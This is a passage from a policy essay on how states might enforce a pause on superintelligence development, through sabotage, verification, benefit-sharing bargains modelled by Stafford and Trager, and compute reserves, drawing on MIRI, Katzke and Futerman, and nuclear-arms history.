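MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also gives reasons to doubt that sabotage would stop a project after a rival detects it. Developers who discover sabotage of a training run can restart from an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In two role-playing exercises about AI races, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other. This slowed both sides, but the author had not yet seen it stop either one.

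A delay can still be valuable. If a violator needs eight more months and the others need ten to respond, sabotage that delays the violator by three months gives them enough time. But they can't sabotage a project they haven't found. Destroying the large, visible data centres might even help a hidden project, because the project would then have a bigger share of the remaining chips.

MIRI also points out that the plan is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. They could threaten something else, such as unrelated industries, but that would be much more likely to start a wider war.

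### Enforcement under an agreement

*Refining MAIM* recommends acting earlier, against the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. MIRI's draft agreement takes this approach. Its members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go as far as destroying a violator's AI infrastructure. They would make the same threat against countries that refused to join or accept monitoring.

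This has some advantages over MAIM. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge how close a laboratory is to superintelligence. The members would have agreed beforehand on what justified an attack. If they had all stopped their own projects, the target would have less reason to think they wanted to overtake it.

But the early steps may be too slow. Sanctions and negotiations failed to stop Iran's enrichment for years, and a violator with a large hidden stock of chips might need only months. The later steps would be hardest to use against the countries that matter most. If the United States or China cheated, the other would be the main enforcer, which would bring back the commitment problem.

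MIRI expects governments that truly feared extinction to insist on "verification at gunpoint". A suspected country would have to convince the others that it was not doing dangerous research, or they would destroy its means of doing it. If ordinary inspections left too much doubt, the others would spend billions on better ones or demand more intrusive access. This would make stalling much less attractive to a cheating country, but it would endanger an innocent one that could not prove its innocence, as Iraq could not in 2003 even with inspectors searching wherever they liked.

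### Whether winning a race is worth it

A government has less reason to cheat if it does not expect to benefit from winning. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. Its argument starts from two assumptions made by supporters of an American race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that other governments understand this.

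Rivals who expected to lose their nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack the project before it finished. They might hold back if they could steal its results, but then the project would not give the leading country much of an advantage. A system able to defeat any army would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and a race would give them less time to learn how to control it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's courts and legislature, so an American project meant to protect democracy from China might end democracy in the United States.

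Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma. In their example, two countries that both hold back get 10 each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (Their table seems to swap the last two payoffs, but the intended order is clear from the text.) With these payoffs, a country would hold back if it thought the chance that the other would too was more than about 11%.

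That figure is low because a lone winner gains so little. If the winner got 9 instead of 2, each country would have to be more than 50% sure that the other would not race. If the winner got more than 10, racing would be better whatever the other did. A government that was confident it could control superintelligence, and did not mind who held power at home, might well see the choice that way.

In another of their examples, monitoring could change whether the United States develops superintelligence. Suppose it thinks that doing so carries a 10% risk of disaster, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence, which it considers as bad as that disaster. A government concerned only with survival would then go ahead. If monitoring lowered its estimate of China's chances to 5%, it would hold back.

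Katzke and Futerman think a secret project is unlikely to succeed because it would need so much energy, equipment and skilled labour. If they are wrong, a violator could escape the danger of attack. It would still face the other two dangers, but these would deter it only if its leaders took them seriously.

### Sharing the benefits

A leading state could also give its rival a reason not to race, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty promised civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a bargain for AI mathematically.

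In the model, two states can fund research in each round. Research may produce a useful discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Eventually one discovery will be the breakthrough that wins the race, but nobody knows when. Under the deal, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both race from then on.

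Sharing technology with the follower can work better than paying it money to stay out of the race, because sharing keeps the follower close enough to credibly threaten to rejoin. If the leader paid money instead, its technological lead would grow until the follower was too far behind to threaten it, and the leader could then stop paying. A follower that foresaw this would start racing before it fell that far behind. The leader would expect that and stop paying even sooner, so in some cases the deal would fail from the start.

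Whether the bargain works depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the follower would rather try to overtake. With a gap of three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it prefers not to share. With other parameter values, the bargain works for a wider range of gaps, but if ordinary discoveries are profitable enough, it doesn't work at any gap.

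Stafford and Trager also tried a version in which the follower can do research in secret and the leader cannot check directly. The bargain still holds in some cases. The follower gets the leader's technology for free, so secret research may not be worth doing, especially if the breakthrough is probably far away. An accident would also expose the secret research. In another version, the follower cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over technology on a fixed schedule, which can also work.

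These results show that a deal can survive without verification if neither side gains by cheating. They are less reassuring when the breakthrough seems near and would be decisive, because secret research is then most tempting. The follower also has to let the leader reach the breakthrough first, and the leader does not share that final discovery. Nothing then stops the leader from using its new power against the follower. In the model, the follower cannot attack to prevent this, but a real government might.

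Shared technology may also help a cheater. Stafford and Trager cite research suggesting that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, though one of those studies found that joining the treaty made this less likely. Safe and dangerous knowledge may be even harder to separate in AI. A leader could let others use its AI systems without explaining how they work, but the follower would then fall behind and lose its means of holding the leader to the deal.

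### Keeping a reserve

The remaining option is to be ready to catch up with a cheater. Eight months after Iklé's article appeared, the Soviet Union ended a pause in nuclear testing that it, the United States and Britain had observed since late 1958. After preparing in secret, it began a large series of atmospheric tests. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. When the United States ratified the partial test ban in 1963, its government promised to keep facilities ready so that it could restart faster next time.

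For AI, a reserve might consist of monitored chips doing ordinary work, with researchers and plans ready to redirect them. Suppose a violator has 100,000 hidden chips and needs 24 months to gain a decisive advantage, while the other states have a million chips in reserve. If ten times the computing power made the work six times faster, as the AI Futures Project guesses for a related case, the other states could do the same work in four months. If restarting took another three months, they would finish first if they discovered the violation in month 15, but one month after the violator if they discovered it in month 18.

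A reserve therefore gives monitors more time, though they still have to find the violation. It would not be enough if the violator had much better algorithms, or if the researchers on call had lost their skills after years of other work. It would also tempt the host government, because a million chips ready for forbidden research would be ideal for a breakout. The parties would have to divide the reserve or guard it together, but neither arrangement would prevent a powerful host from seizing the chips on its territory.

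Some governments might rely on catching up even without a formal reserve. Delaney suggests that China could decide against attacking American data centres because it expected to follow closely behind, perhaps by stealing American models. It might still lack the chips to make full use of them.

Catching up would also not answer Iklé's objection, because a state that cheated and was only overtaken might be no worse off than if it had never signed. The other states could threaten to keep their new lead as a punishment, but they would then hold the advantage that the agreement was meant to deny everyone. If MIRI is right that nobody can yet control superintelligence, using the reserve would also bring a second dangerous project close to completion.
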